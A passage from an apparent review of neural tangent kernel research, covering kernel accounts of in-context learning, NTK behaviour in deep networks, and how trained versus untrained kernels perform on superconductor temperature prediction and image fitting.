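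As the number of training contexts grows, a rotation-invariant kernel first learns the average task, then the degree-3 part, and finally the higher-degree terms that identify individual tasks. With 16 tasks in five dimensions, the error on new tasks falls and then rises again, and measurements up to 50,000 contexts agree closely with the theory. So a fixed kernel reproduces an effect that researchers had often attributed to competing circuits inside a network. Turnbull and Simon also trained transformers, which do learn features, and found that making the set of training tasks more Gaussian, without adding tasks, substantially delayed memorisation, as the kernel theory suggests. They accept that feature learning makes in-context learning more efficient.

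The NTK can also be defended for very deep networks, where it becomes uninformative if only the depth grows. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (St-Arnaud, 2025) shows that infinitely wide ReLU networks still give useful predictions on large datasets if the depth and the stopping time are scaled together properly.

Kaplan, Kotliar and Sengupta (2026), in *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels*, trained a network to predict the temperature at which a material becomes superconducting from its chemical composition. They then ran kernel ridge regression using the network's NTK from before training and its NTK from after training.

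| Method | Mean absolute error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 2.11 K | 7.20 K |
| NTK after training | 2.24 K | 7.61 K |
| NTK before training | 21.7 K | 31.9 K |

The trained kernel reproduces nearly all of the network's accuracy, and fewer than ten of its eigenvalues are large. The gap between the trained and untrained kernels probably overstates how much training improved accuracy. The mean temperature is 17.5 K, so predicting zero for every material would give a mean error of about 17.5 K, which is less than the untrained kernel's error. With a better ridge penalty, the untrained kernel should have done at least as well as predicting zero.

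A trained network's kernel depends on the data used to train the network. Vyas and colleagues trained networks on between 1,000 and 1,024,000 images, extracted the kernel each time, and used it to fit 500 images. Kernels from networks trained on more images performed better. They also extracted a kernel after training on a fixed number of images and fitted it to increasingly large datasets. Its error still fell more slowly than the network's.
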